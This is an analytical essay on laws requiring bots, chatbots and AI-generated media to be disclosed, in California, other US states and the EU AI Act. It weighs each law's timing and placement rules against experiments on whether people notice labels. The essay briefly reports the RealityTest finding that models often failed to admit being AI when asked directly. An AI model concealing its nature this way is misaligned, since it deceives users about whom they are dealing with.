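A person who discloses a bot is not liable if the disclosure is clear, conspicuous and "reasonably designed to inform" the people the bot communicates with. The last requirement is useful because it focuses on whether people learn that they are dealing with a bot. But the law doesn't specify where or when the disclosure must appear. The owner of an automated account might put "bot" in its profile and claim to have complied, although people who see its posts in a feed rarely look at the profile. The law also has no penalty of its own, so prosecutors have to rely on the state's general law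 against unfair business practices.

California has a stricter rule for calls from machines that dial numbers and play recorded messages. According to *Bots* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a live human voice must first introduce the call, ask whether the person agrees to hear the message, and say if the message uses an artificial voice. People are unlikely to miss a notice that requires an answer. However, the rule may not cover a bot that composes its replies during the call, because it is not playing a recording.

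AB 410, introduced in February 2025, would have removed the requirement to show deceptive intent. It covered any bot, whatever its purpose, that communicates autonomously and that a reasonable person could believe is human. The bot would have had to disclose that it was a bot when it first communicated with someone, answer truthfully when asked about its identity, and not try to mislead people about it. An earlier draft required disclosure before any interaction. The committee thought this was technically simple because a company could use the bot's first message or a banner at the top or bottom of the chat box.

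Unlike a banner, a first message scrolls away, and the bill did not require the bot to repeat it when someone came back months later or when a bot took over from an employee. The duty to answer truthfully would have helped some people in these situations, but it would also have exposed companies to penalties. In the *RealityTest* experiments, even the text model that disclosed most often did so in only 92 percent of replies to direct questions. If a court had treated each failure as a violation, 1,000 such questions would have produced about 80 violations and $80,000 in penalties. Companies would therefore have had a strong reason to specifically instruct their bots to disclose, which the experiments had not done.

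According to LegiScan's *Bots* (2025), the Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2 on 3 June 2025, and a Senate committee approved it 13 to 0 in July. The Senate Appropriations Committee, which considers the cost of bills, then held the bill on 29 August without a vote on its merits. It did not become law before the two-year session ended in August 2026, and the 2018 rule remains in force.

### Large companies' customer service bots

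The closest successor to AB 410 is AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2026. It applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), these businesses may not represent a customer service chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is "artificially generated and not human" if a reasonable person is likely to be misled.

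Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026) reports that from 1 January these businesses must tell customers when they are interacting with an AI chatbot, but the law requires no notice when the chatbot is obviously an AI. Each company has to judge whether this is obvious, and it may underestimate how many customers are confused. In the *RealityTest* survey, most of the encounters that British adults described as leaving them unsure whether they were dealing with an AI involved customer service.

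AB 1609 requires the disclosure to appear in the medium the chatbot uses, so a company cannot answer the phone with a synthetic voice and disclose it only on its website. The disclosure must also tell customers that they are not talking to a human, so "virtual assistant" or "automated service" is not enough on its own.

The law's main weakness is that it doesn't specify when a bot must disclose its identity. A sales bot could wait until near the end of a call, after the customer has agreed to buy. Prosecutors could argue that such a late notice is not clear and conspicuous, but requiring disclosure in the greeting would have avoided that dispute. The law also doesn't require a new notice when an employee hands a conversation back to a bot.

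Customers who notice the disclosure have a right to ask for a human agent during business hours. The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. Only public prosecutors can sue, for up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

### How the companion-chatbot notice shrank

Early drafts of SB 243 required a notice for every user of a companion chatbot. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a comparison of the drafts, shows that legislators replaced "periodically" with a fixed schedule in March 2025. That schedule was still in the bill in July, but the version that became law in October kept it only for some users.

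| Version | Who must receive a notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | All users | "Periodically" |
| March to July 2025 | All users | At the start of each interaction and at least every three hours |
| October 2025, as enacted | Users, if a reasonable person would be misled | Not specified |
| | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours |
| September 2026, amended by SB 1119 | Users, if a reasonable person would be misled | Not specified |
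| | Child users | "Periodically" in extended interactions, from July 2027 |

Industry groups had objected to the reminder schedule. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) quotes TechNet, a trade association, which argued that general-purpose models didn't need reminders because they are less likely than a realistic character to deceive anyone. The committee replied that people can become attached to ChatGPT even when they know it is an AI, and that it wanted to protect them too, since the bill was not mainly about deception.

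The final trigger fits TechNet's view of the problem better than the committee's. An adult who depends on a companion chatbot but knows it is a machine need not receive any notice. The evidence partly supports this change, because a notice cannot inform people who already know, and nobody has shown that reminders reduce attachment. But it also removed the opening notice, which would have reached unaware adults before they confided in the chatbot.

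Whether "a reasonable person" would be misled is hard to decide in advance. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment recognised the chatbot, while almost nobody in the group chats run by Yan and colleagues recognised an AI teammate. In false-advertising cases, California courts ask whether a significant portion of reasonable consumers could be misled. Suppose a companion app has a million adult users in California and 5 percent of them think a person writes the replies. If 5 percent is too few, the operator does not have to tell those 50,000 people that they are talking to an AI.

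The law also does not specify whether to assume that person sees the operator's existing label. If a court assumed so, a company could argue that because most users understand its small badge, it owes the others no better notice.

When the duty applies, the enacted text of the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires a clear and conspicuous notification that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". The phrase "not human" is hard to misunderstand. But an operator could show the notification only once, on the account-creation screen, and argue that it had complied, even though anyone who reached the chat another way would never see it.

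Users injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. TechNet warned that this would punish companies for trivial faults, such as a glitch that delayed a three-hour reminder. The injury requirement addresses much of that concern, since a late reminder alone would not be grounds to sue. It also makes the notice rule hard to enforce, because a user has to show that a missing or unreadable notice caused harm.

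### New rules for children

SB 243 required reminders only when an operator knew that a user was a minor, so an operator that never checked ages could avoid the duty. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, closes that gap by requiring operators either to determine users' ages or to give everyone most of the protections meant for children. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and that OpenAI supported it.

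From July 2027, *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires an operator that admits children to have a way of telling them that they are interacting with AI, in language and a format suited to a child. The operator must repeat the notice periodically during extended interactions. The duty to notify applies whether or not a reasonable person would be misled. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion. Children would get much of the protection that AB 410 proposed for everyone who asks a bot what it is.

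The word "periodically" is vaguer than the three-hour rule it replaces, but by default the law also limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, so a child within those limits would never have reached a three-hour reminder. An operator might still claim that a session of an hour or less is not "extended" and show no reminder.

Minors may also go without required reminders for the first half of 2027. Read alone, SB 1119 would create this gap because it deletes the old reminder rule for minors without setting a later date for the deletion, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January after the governor signs them. But Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that a second law signed on the same day also amends SB 243, so whether the gap is real depends on both laws.

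The most promising part of SB 1119 for disclosure is its standard for children's safeguards. Disclosures must be "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child", which covers two of the steps at which notices fail. By 2028, and every two years after that, operators must also test whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features in the interface.

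However, the law sets no passing score for these tests, and a child can find a notice without understanding it. Operators would learn more if they also asked the children who or what they thought had been replying to them.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue over violations of the main safeguards, including the AI notice. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the other AI and privacy bills of that session left enforcement to public authorities.

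### Health messages

AB 3030 has the most detailed placement rules of these laws. Since January 2025, it has required clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities to add a disclaimer when generative AI writes a message about a patient's health.

| Medium | Where the disclaimer goes |
|---|---|
| Letters, emails and similar messages | Prominently at the beginning |
| Online chat | Prominently displayed throughout |
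| Audio | Spoken at the start and the end |
| Video | Prominently displayed throughout |

Most of these choices fit the evidence, including MediaScience's test, in which continuous text was the most effective label. A disclaimer at the beginning of an email is also better placed than one above a news headline, provided it is the first line people read. If a clinic put it in a banner with its logo and address, it could meet the rule and many readers could still miss the disclaimer.

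For audio, the opening disclaimer matters most, because a patient who hears only the closing one has already described their symptoms. Repeating the disclaimer at the end still helps. After correction for guessing, about 44 percent of Pfeuffer's participants missed a spoken notice. If callers missed each disclaimer independently at that rate, about 19 percent would miss both. The true figure would probably be higher, because a distracted caller is likely to miss both.

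Providers can omit the disclaimer if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This avoids a likely misunderstanding, because many people take "AI-generated" to mean that no human was involved. But the exemption may cover a doctor who skims 50 drafts in ten minutes, and the patients would not learn that AI wrote their messages.

AB 3030 also excludes administrative matters such as appointments and bills. AB 1609 exempts hospitals' communications about the same subjects, so a hospital's billing bot could be exempt from both laws. AB 1979, another law that takes effect in January 2027, may cover some of these cases. Focal News reports that the law will require medical practices to tell patients when they use AI and how to reach a human instead.

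### Images, video and sound

The AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to companies whose publicly available AI generators have more than a million monthly users. It distinguishes a "manifest" disclosure, which people can see or hear, from a "latent" one, which is hidden in the file for software to detect. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) reports that AB 853 delayed the Act's start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms and for makers of cameras and other recording devices.

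Under the Act, the visible label must be clear, conspicuous, suited to the medium, understandable to a reasonable person and very difficult to remove. But the company only has to offer this label to the person using the generator, who can decline it, as someone making a fake photograph of an arrest would. Only the hidden disclosure is compulsory, and the Act does not cover text.

Whether viewers learn anything then depends on the platform. From January 2027, AB 853 requires large platforms to look for hidden information about a file's origin, tell users when it is available and let them inspect it. A platform might try to comply with a small icon that opens a panel of technical details. Few people would open the panel unless they already doubted the picture, so the visible label could be least useful to unsuspecting viewers, who most need it.

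SB 1050 requires advertisers to include a clear and conspicuous disclosure when an advertisement prominently features a "synthetic performer", an AI-made human who is not recognisable as any real person. Tobey and colleagues note that it covers audio-only advertisements, unlike a similar New York law. An advertiser might choose an icon, which viewers in MediaScience's test liked best, but it informed only about 3 percent of those who needed to be told.

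The definition also excludes a clone of a podcast host's voice, because listeners recognise the host. A separate bill, SB 1111, addresses unauthorised impersonation of recognisable people. If the host agrees to the clone, neither measure requires the advertiser to tell listeners that the host never spoke the words.

### Different clocks in other states

Other states time their notices differently. New York requires a companion chatbot to show the opening notice no more than once a day. This limit keeps the notice from becoming routine for people who open an app often, while still showing it before the day's first conversation. Washington's 2026 law requires a notice at the start and, like New York's, every three hours, or every hour for minors.

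Utah's law on mental health chatbots requires disclosure before first use, on request, and at the start of a conversation after seven days away. The seven-day rule reminds people who may have forgotten what they were talking to, without repeating the notice to daily users. It seems the best suited of these schedules to informing people, though nobody has tested it against the others. Maine's law covers chatbots used in trade and has a test similar to California's reasonable-person test.

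### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that AB 410 would be unconstitutional because it required disclosure from every bot that could pass for human. The group distinguished this from a rule limited to malicious or deceptive bots. Some chatbots deliver answers that a person wrote in advance, so requiring the bot to say it is a bot changes how that person speaks.

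The state's burden in defending a law depends on the kind of speech it regulates. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) explains that a law aimed at the content of speech must normally serve a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means. Courts are more lenient about laws on commercial speech, which generally survive if they directly advance a substantial government interest. AB 1609 should therefore be easier to defend than AB 410, which would also have covered political and artistic bots.

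One of the Assembly committee's replies to the Foundation was that AI has no free-speech rights, and that a model trained on data is less closely tied to a human's message than a program with scripted answers. The committee cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that technology may weaken the link between an AI's actions and its makers' right to speak. This reply doesn't settle the matter, because a disclosure law compels the company or person who uses the bot, and they do have free-speech rights. The committee also accepted that some people shape a bot's words so closely that it expresses their views.

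The committee also argued that courts routinely uphold disclosure rules because they restrict speech less than a ban does. It quoted a case about New York's demand that charities give state officials their donors' names, which is a poor comparison with a notice to a listener. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a similar California demand. A better argument is that "this is a bot" is a short factual statement that leaves the bot free to discuss anything. The committee added that people have an important interest in knowing whether they are talking to a human, wherever they could be mistaken. That interest does not depend on disclosure making bots less persuasive, which would be hard to show given the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues.

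The objection becomes stronger as a label becomes more prominent. California's AB 2839, a 2024 law on deceptive AI content about elections, required parody videos to carry a label in type at least as large as the largest other text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied Kamala Harris using an imitation of her voice, challenged the law. A federal judge found that the label would fill the whole screen in his video and blocked most of the law in October 2024, then struck it down in 2025.

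In 2019 a federal appeals court also blocked San Francisco's health warning on advertisements for sugary drinks. The warning had to cover 20 percent of the advertisement, and the court saw evidence that half that size would be as effective. A legislature that wants large AI labels should therefore test smaller ones first, so it can show a court how many more people the larger label informs.

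## What the EU AI Act requires, tested against the evidence

California mostly lets companies decide when to disclose, but the EU's AI Act requires disclosure "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". This rule is in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The article sets separate duties for providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own names, and deployers, which use AI systems professionally.

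| Paragraph | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact with people | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI |
| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate text, images, video or audio | Mark the output so that software can detect it |
| 50(3) | Deployers of systems that read emotions or sort people by bodily traits | Tell the people exposed to the system |
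| 50(4) | Deployers that publish deepfakes or certain texts on public matters | Disclose that AI made or altered the content |

Paragraph 5 sets the deadline and requires every disclosure to be "clear and distinguishable", but the article doesn't specify a size, position or wording. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets all four duties. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in June 2026, is voluntary. It adds placement rules for AI-made content but does not cover chatbots.

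### Labels for people and marks for software

The deployer that publishes a deepfake must add a label that people can see or hear, and the provider of the generator must mark the output so that software can detect it. Under the Code, most images, videos and recordings carry both digitally signed information in the file and an imperceptible watermark in the content. Plain text cannot hold the signed information, so it needs only the watermark. The Code exempts passages shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) because watermarks in them are unreliable.

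According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), generators already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. Companies still had to provide visible labels and chatbot notices from August.

Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks. For these marks, the Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when someone decides to check where content came from. The marks can therefore confirm a suspicion, but they don't help a viewer who mistakes a synthetic photograph for a real one and never checks.

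Platforms could close this gap by reading the marks and displaying a visible label. California will require large platforms to do this in some form from January 2027. But under the AI Act, a platform that only hosts other people's content is not a deployer. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve labels and help people detect AI content, but it does not treat either as a duty under the Act.

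Private individuals have no labelling duty either, even for deepfakes they post on social media, unless they act professionally, for example by regularly earning money from their posts. A feed can therefore lawfully contain a company's labelled deepfake next to a private user's unlabelled one. Viewers who know that the EU requires labels may wrongly conclude that the unlabelled one is real.

### A standard that most tested labels would fail

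In its guidelines, the European Commission defines information as clear if people can notice, understand and access it, and as distinguishable if they can easily separate it from its surroundings. A disclosure fails if people can easily miss it under normal conditions, for example because it is in a manual or behind layers of menus. These definitions suit the evidence well because they depend on what people notice and understand as well as on what the publisher displays.

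The Commission does not say how many people a label has to reach. In the news experiment by Adena and colleagues, the line under the AI image informed about 11 percent of the readers who needed it. Continuous text, the best label in MediaScience's video test, informed about 20 percent of the viewers who needed it. If a label that four in five of these viewers miss counts as "easily" overlooked, even the best label in that test would break the rule.

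Chatbots can meet a much higher standard. After correction for guessing, about 97 percent of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants remembered the notice on the opening card and banner ((97.8 − 29.5) ÷ (100 − 29.5)). A chatbot company controls the whole screen and can make people pass a notice before they type, while a publisher's label competes for attention with the article or picture around it. An authority could reasonably accept a lower rate of noticing for pictures than for chatbots, but it would first need to know what share of people notice the labels on pictures.

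The Code doesn't require anyone to measure whether people notice the labels. Providers that sign must test their machine-readable marks before launch and regularly afterwards, in conditions that represent real use. Deployers only have to check that their visible labels follow the design and placement rules. In evidence to the group that drafted the labelling rules, the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc had recommended testing icons and their accompanying messages with users before deployment. California's SB 1119 does require operators of companion chatbots to test whether children can find and use their safety features.

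The Act exempts AI systems used only for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell a talking AI from a human. Researchers can therefore still run a control group that gets no notice, which they need to calculate how many people realize they are talking to an AI because of the notice.

### Notices for chatbots, phone agents and AI agents

For text chats, the Commission suggests a prominent banner such as "You are interacting with an AI system" or a greeting in the chatbot's first message. Providers may add a permanent badge where the context and risks justify it. The Commission recommends placing notices near where people type or read replies, particularly for children and people who know little about technology. This position is sensible because people have to look there to use the chatbot, though nobody has compared it with a header in a chat window.

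The guidelines also list disclosures that are not enough on their own:

- terms and conditions, web addresses and documentation
- marks that only software can read
- ambiguous words such as "assistant"
- general statements such as "Services on this website use AI"
- technical descriptions such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models)

Most of this list fits the evidence, since the experiments on "partner content" and "#gifted" labels suggest that many people will not understand what an indirect label implies.

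In its guidelines, the Commission requires providers to tell people explicitly that the other party is not human, but its model sentence for phone calls, "This is an AI-powered assistant", is ambiguous. A caller could take "AI-powered" to describe a tool that an employee uses. "I'm an AI system, not a person" would be clearer and just as short.

The Commission also considers a tone alone insufficient, which is consistent with the experiment by Mandolfo and colleagues. For longer calls, it recommends spoken reminders where appropriate, especially after an interruption or when the AI's role changes.

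Paragraph 5 sets a deadline for disclosure, whereas California's AB 1609 does not specify when a company's bot must disclose itself. In the EU, a provider could not design a sales bot like the one in the experiment by Luo and colleagues to disclose itself only after the customer had decided.

The Act also covers handovers better than California's law does. If an employee starts a chat and a bot takes over, the notice is due at that point, because it is the customer's first interaction with the AI. When a service mixes AI replies with human ones, the Commission expects a disclosure for the AI's replies, unless an employee has properly reviewed and sent them. A bot that returns after an employee has left is a harder case, because the customer may already have seen a notice at the start.

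A shop that rents a chatbot might name it Maria and give it a photograph of a woman. Under paragraph 1, the chatbot's provider must still make sure that people are informed they are dealing with an AI, no matter who deploys it. The safest design is therefore a notice that the shop cannot switch off.

The same paragraph covers AI agents that send emails, make bookings or negotiate for someone. The Commission expects an agent to disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. If its provider can't predict when it will interact with people, the agent must disclose that it is an AI whenever interaction is reasonably likely. This seems worth requiring, because an email has no chat window to suggest that a bot wrote it, and people recognise AI-written text little better than chance. The Commission's example puts the label at the top of the email. The label needs to be part of the text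 there rather than in a banner beside a logo.

### One notice or several

The Commission considers one prominent notice before a person first uses a system "likely to suffice" in most cases. That is reasonable for a ten-minute chat about a parcel, but it works less well for a patient who uses a clinic's chatbot in January and returns in June, having forgotten that it is an AI.

Elsewhere, the guidelines call for a notice at least once at the start of an interactive session. A company that follows the advice on first interactions might show the patient only one notice, while a company that follows the advice on sessions would show another in June. The session rule is safer, but someone who opens an app six times a day would see six notices. Utah's seven-day rule would help the patient without bothering the frequent user.

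The Commission thinks providers will probably need periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as those involving children or older people, financial or health advice, emotional distress, or companion chatbots that people may come to depend on. It does not set an interval, so a provider could remind users every 20 minutes or every three hours and defend either as proportionate.

That list also combines two aims, informing people and reducing their attachment. A notice just before a chatbot asks about symptoms would tell a patient who expects a nurse that they are talking to an AI, but there is no evidence that reminders make people less attached to a companion they already know is an AI.

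The Commission recognises that too many notices can backfire, and advises providers to avoid "habituation effects", which it also calls "banner blindness". Researchers use the two terms for different problems. Habituation comes from repetition, while banner blindness depends on where a notice is and what it looks like. A company that confuses them might show its notice less often but leave it in a strip at the top of the screen, where people would still miss it.

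The guidelines also require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems likely to be confused about it. This goes further than the proposal by Gausen and colleagues, which would let a chatbot stay in character unless the user asked directly. Under the Commission's rule, an indirect question such as "Are you married?" could require disclosure if it suggested that the user was confused.

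*RealityTest* suggests that models would often break this rule unless specifically instructed to disclose that they are AI. Providers will also have to decide how a role-play app should handle a user who is playing along, since interrupting the role-play with a disclosure at every personal question would make the app almost unusable.

### When an AI is too obvious to need a notice

Providers do not have to give a notice if it is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are interacting with an AI. This exemption resembles California's reasonable-person test, but the Commission interprets it much more narrowly. The provider has to demonstrate that there is "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience.

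The Commission also rejects the argument that everyone now expects bots. It points out that people can know chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one in a particular conversation, as participants in Yan and colleagues' group chats did.

Providers can use the exception for systems such as coding tools available only to professional programmers or computer-controlled characters in a single-player game. They generally can't use it for systems open to the public, because children, older people and people with disabilities may be less likely to realise they are dealing with AI. The Commission specifically rules out the exception for helpdesk chatbots whose replies users may mistake for a human's.

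Notices will therefore appear in many chats where they inform almost nobody, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. But if 2 percent of a service's ten million users did not recognise the AI, that would be 200,000 people, and an opening notice takes the others only a moment to read. A stronger objection is that people who see needless notices everywhere may stop reading the ones they need. That is a reason to keep notices brief where nearly everyone knows they are talking to an AI, though it hardly justifies leaving them out.

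A separate exception covers systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crime, such as an AI that poses as a suspect's contact online. It does not cover chatbots that let the public report crimes, so a victim who describes an assault to a police chatbot must be told that it is an AI.

### Which pictures and recordings count as deepfakes

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic face that belongs to nobody can therefore be a deepfake, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't. This broad reading makes sense because people are bad at spotting synthetic faces even when asked to look for them.

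The definition also covers cloned voices, so a podcast needs a label if it clones the voices of its regular presenters. An ad needs a label if AI makes the product look better than it is, but not if it shows a real car against an AI-made background that misleads nobody about the car.

Advertisers still have to judge their own work, as they do under the IAB's voluntary framework, but the Commission gives them less freedom. Disclosure can be required even if they did not intend to mislead anyone, and they must consider children and other foreseeable viewers who are easier to mislead than the average adult.

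Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works can have a lighter disclosure that does not spoil them. The Code allows a label beside the video, in the credits or, for an exhibition, on the entrance ticket. These placements avoid the problem that helped defeat California's election law, whose required label would have filled the screen in Christopher Kohls's parody.

The Code requires disclosure by the first exposure, yet it mentions closing credits as well as opening ones. In the experiment by Boerman and colleagues, a notice at the end did not help television viewers, so a film-maker who wants to inform the audience should use the opening credits.

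### Text that an editor has checked

The labelling duty for text covers only material published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It applies to a newspaper's automatic summary of a council decision and a lifestyle article about diets and disease, but not to a novel or a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user.

Even these texts need no label if they were reviewed by a person or were under editorial control, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing them. Under the Commission's standard, the review must include checking the facts, and a grammar check or quick approval is not enough. If AI substantially changes the text after the editor approved it, the exception no longer applies. California's exemption for health messages also depends on human review, but defines that review less precisely.

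There is a good argument for exempting edited text. Readers who see an AI label tend to assume that AI did all the work, so they could trust an article less than they should even though an editor has checked it line by line.

But the exception also gives the label a meaning that readers are unlikely to guess. If publishers label only what the Act requires, an "AI" label on a news article will mean that nobody has properly checked it, while an unlabelled article could have been written by a reporter or by a language model with a careful editor. With only "AI" to go on, readers may think the label is about who wrote the article and miss the more useful information that nobody has properly checked it.

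The exception is also hard to police. The Code requires publishers without established editorial procedures to adopt a review policy and name who is responsible, but it does not require them to keep a record of each review. An authority that suspects an editor of approving 50 articles in an hour may find a good policy but no evidence of whether the editor reviewed them.

### Where the Code puts the label

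For ordinary deepfakes and texts, the Code's general rule is that people must be able to recognise the label immediately, without clicking anything or paying sustained attention. The label must stay visible long enough to be noticed and have enough space around it. A notice behind a "more" link or in a three-dot menu would not meet this rule.

| Medium | Main placement rule | Additional measures |
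|---|---|---|
| Text | At the top, near the headline or in publication details at the start | Explain what AI changed |
| Image | On the image, away from other overlaid elements, for example in the top right corner | Add "generated" or "modified" |
| Video | At the beginning, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals | Show the label throughout; add a spoken notice |
| Audio | Spoken at the beginning, with reminders in long or live recordings where appropriate | Add tones |

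The text rule ensures that the notice comes early enough, but it allows the notice to go at the top of the page, the position that worked worst in Wojdynski and Evans's experiments. Publication details are probably an even worse place, since few readers have any reason to look at them. A label in the byline, where a reporter's name would normally be, is "near the headline" and also where people come across it as they start to read.

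The rule for images fits the evidence much better, because people in the eye-tracking study of an imitation Instagram feed looked at the pictures far more often than at the profile names. The Code requires the label to be part of the picture or appear on it, so a platform label above the picture probably wouldn't be enough for an ordinary deepfake. A label inside the file also stays with the picture when someone reposts it.

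The Code's requirements for the content of that label are less convincing. Only the letters "AI" are compulsory, and adding a word is optional, although the word has the best evidence behind it. An icon without words was the weakest label in MediaScience's test, and few viewers looked at the "PP" logo in the television experiment by Boerman and colleagues. The Commission's own tests also favoured icons with a word.

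The letters are at least clearer than the sparkle symbol that many apps use for AI. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) points out that the sparkle usually marks a feature that uses AI, so people may not realize that it means AI made the content. A label with only a sparkle would not meet the Code's design rule.

Signatories can otherwise design their own labels. The European Commission described the second draft, published in March 2026, as more flexible than the first, with minimum requirements that let signatories find solutions for their own needs. This helps a radio station and a fashion brand follow the same Code, but the "AI" label can then look different on every site, so people will take longer to learn where to find it.

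For video, the Code sensibly provides for people who start watching late. It requires a label after each advertising break, much like the European rules on product placement, and recommends showing the label throughout where possible. But it gives no interval or minimum duration. A brief label would have to appear about every three minutes and 20 seconds to be shown during at least 90 percent of three-minute visits to a live broadcast. Leaving the label on the screen would be simpler, and was also the most effective option in MediaScience's test.

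The Code allows a spoken notice in a video only in addition to a visible one. A publisher that only meets the minimum will therefore leave out the spoken notice, which Pfeuffer's experiment suggests is the more effective of the two.

Under the Code, the spoken disclaimer in audio can be in the language of the recording or in English. A Portuguese listener who speaks no English might not understand "this voice is AI-generated", although the Code also tells signatories to consider their audience's language skills. One passage lets companies replace the spoken words with a distinctive sound if they teach people what it means, but another treats tones only as an addition to a spoken disclaimer. The evidence favours words, at least until most listeners have learned the sound.

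The Code also addresses accessibility, which most experiments ignore. Signatories must make labels readable by screen readers and other assistive technology, and provide audio descriptions or similar cues. This could inform blind people like the participants in *Signals of Provenance*, whom a larger or brighter label would not help.

### Signatories, supervisors and fines

According to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission concluded on 8 July 2026 that the Code adequately covers the duties on marking and labelling. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, endorsed that conclusion the next day.

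The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed by 18 November. The section on machine-readable marks had 103 signatories and the section on visible labels had 219, so 56 organisations had signed both. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft appear only in the list for marks. The list for visible labels includes advertising agencies, several Lithuanian and Greek news sites, and the National Bank of Romania.

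The authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may reduce fines for those that have carried out its measures. Organisations that have not signed must show by other means that they comply with the Act, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's. According to the Code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Still, a signatory with a small "AI" in the corner of its videos has little reason to find out how many viewers notice it, especially if noticing it would reduce clicks or trust.

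National authorities enforce most of Article 50, while the Commission's AI Office supervises chatbots and generators from companies that also built the underlying model. Anyone can complain about a suspected violation. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two is the limit, so a company with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000.

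*EU announces new rules on AI transparency* (Dent, 2026) reported on 3 August that the rules were enforceable across the EU. However, some countries were not ready. Member states had until August 2025 to notify the Commission of their contact point for supervision, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

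Authorities do not appear to have announced any fine or formal case under Article 50 in its first two months. This is weak evidence of compliance, because an authority first has to find an unlabelled deepfake and establish who published it. The authorities' first decisions on visible labels will matter more than the size of the fines, because nobody yet knows whether a label that most viewers miss counts as "clear and distinguishable". The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years and could then add a minimum label size, a compulsory word or a test with real viewers.
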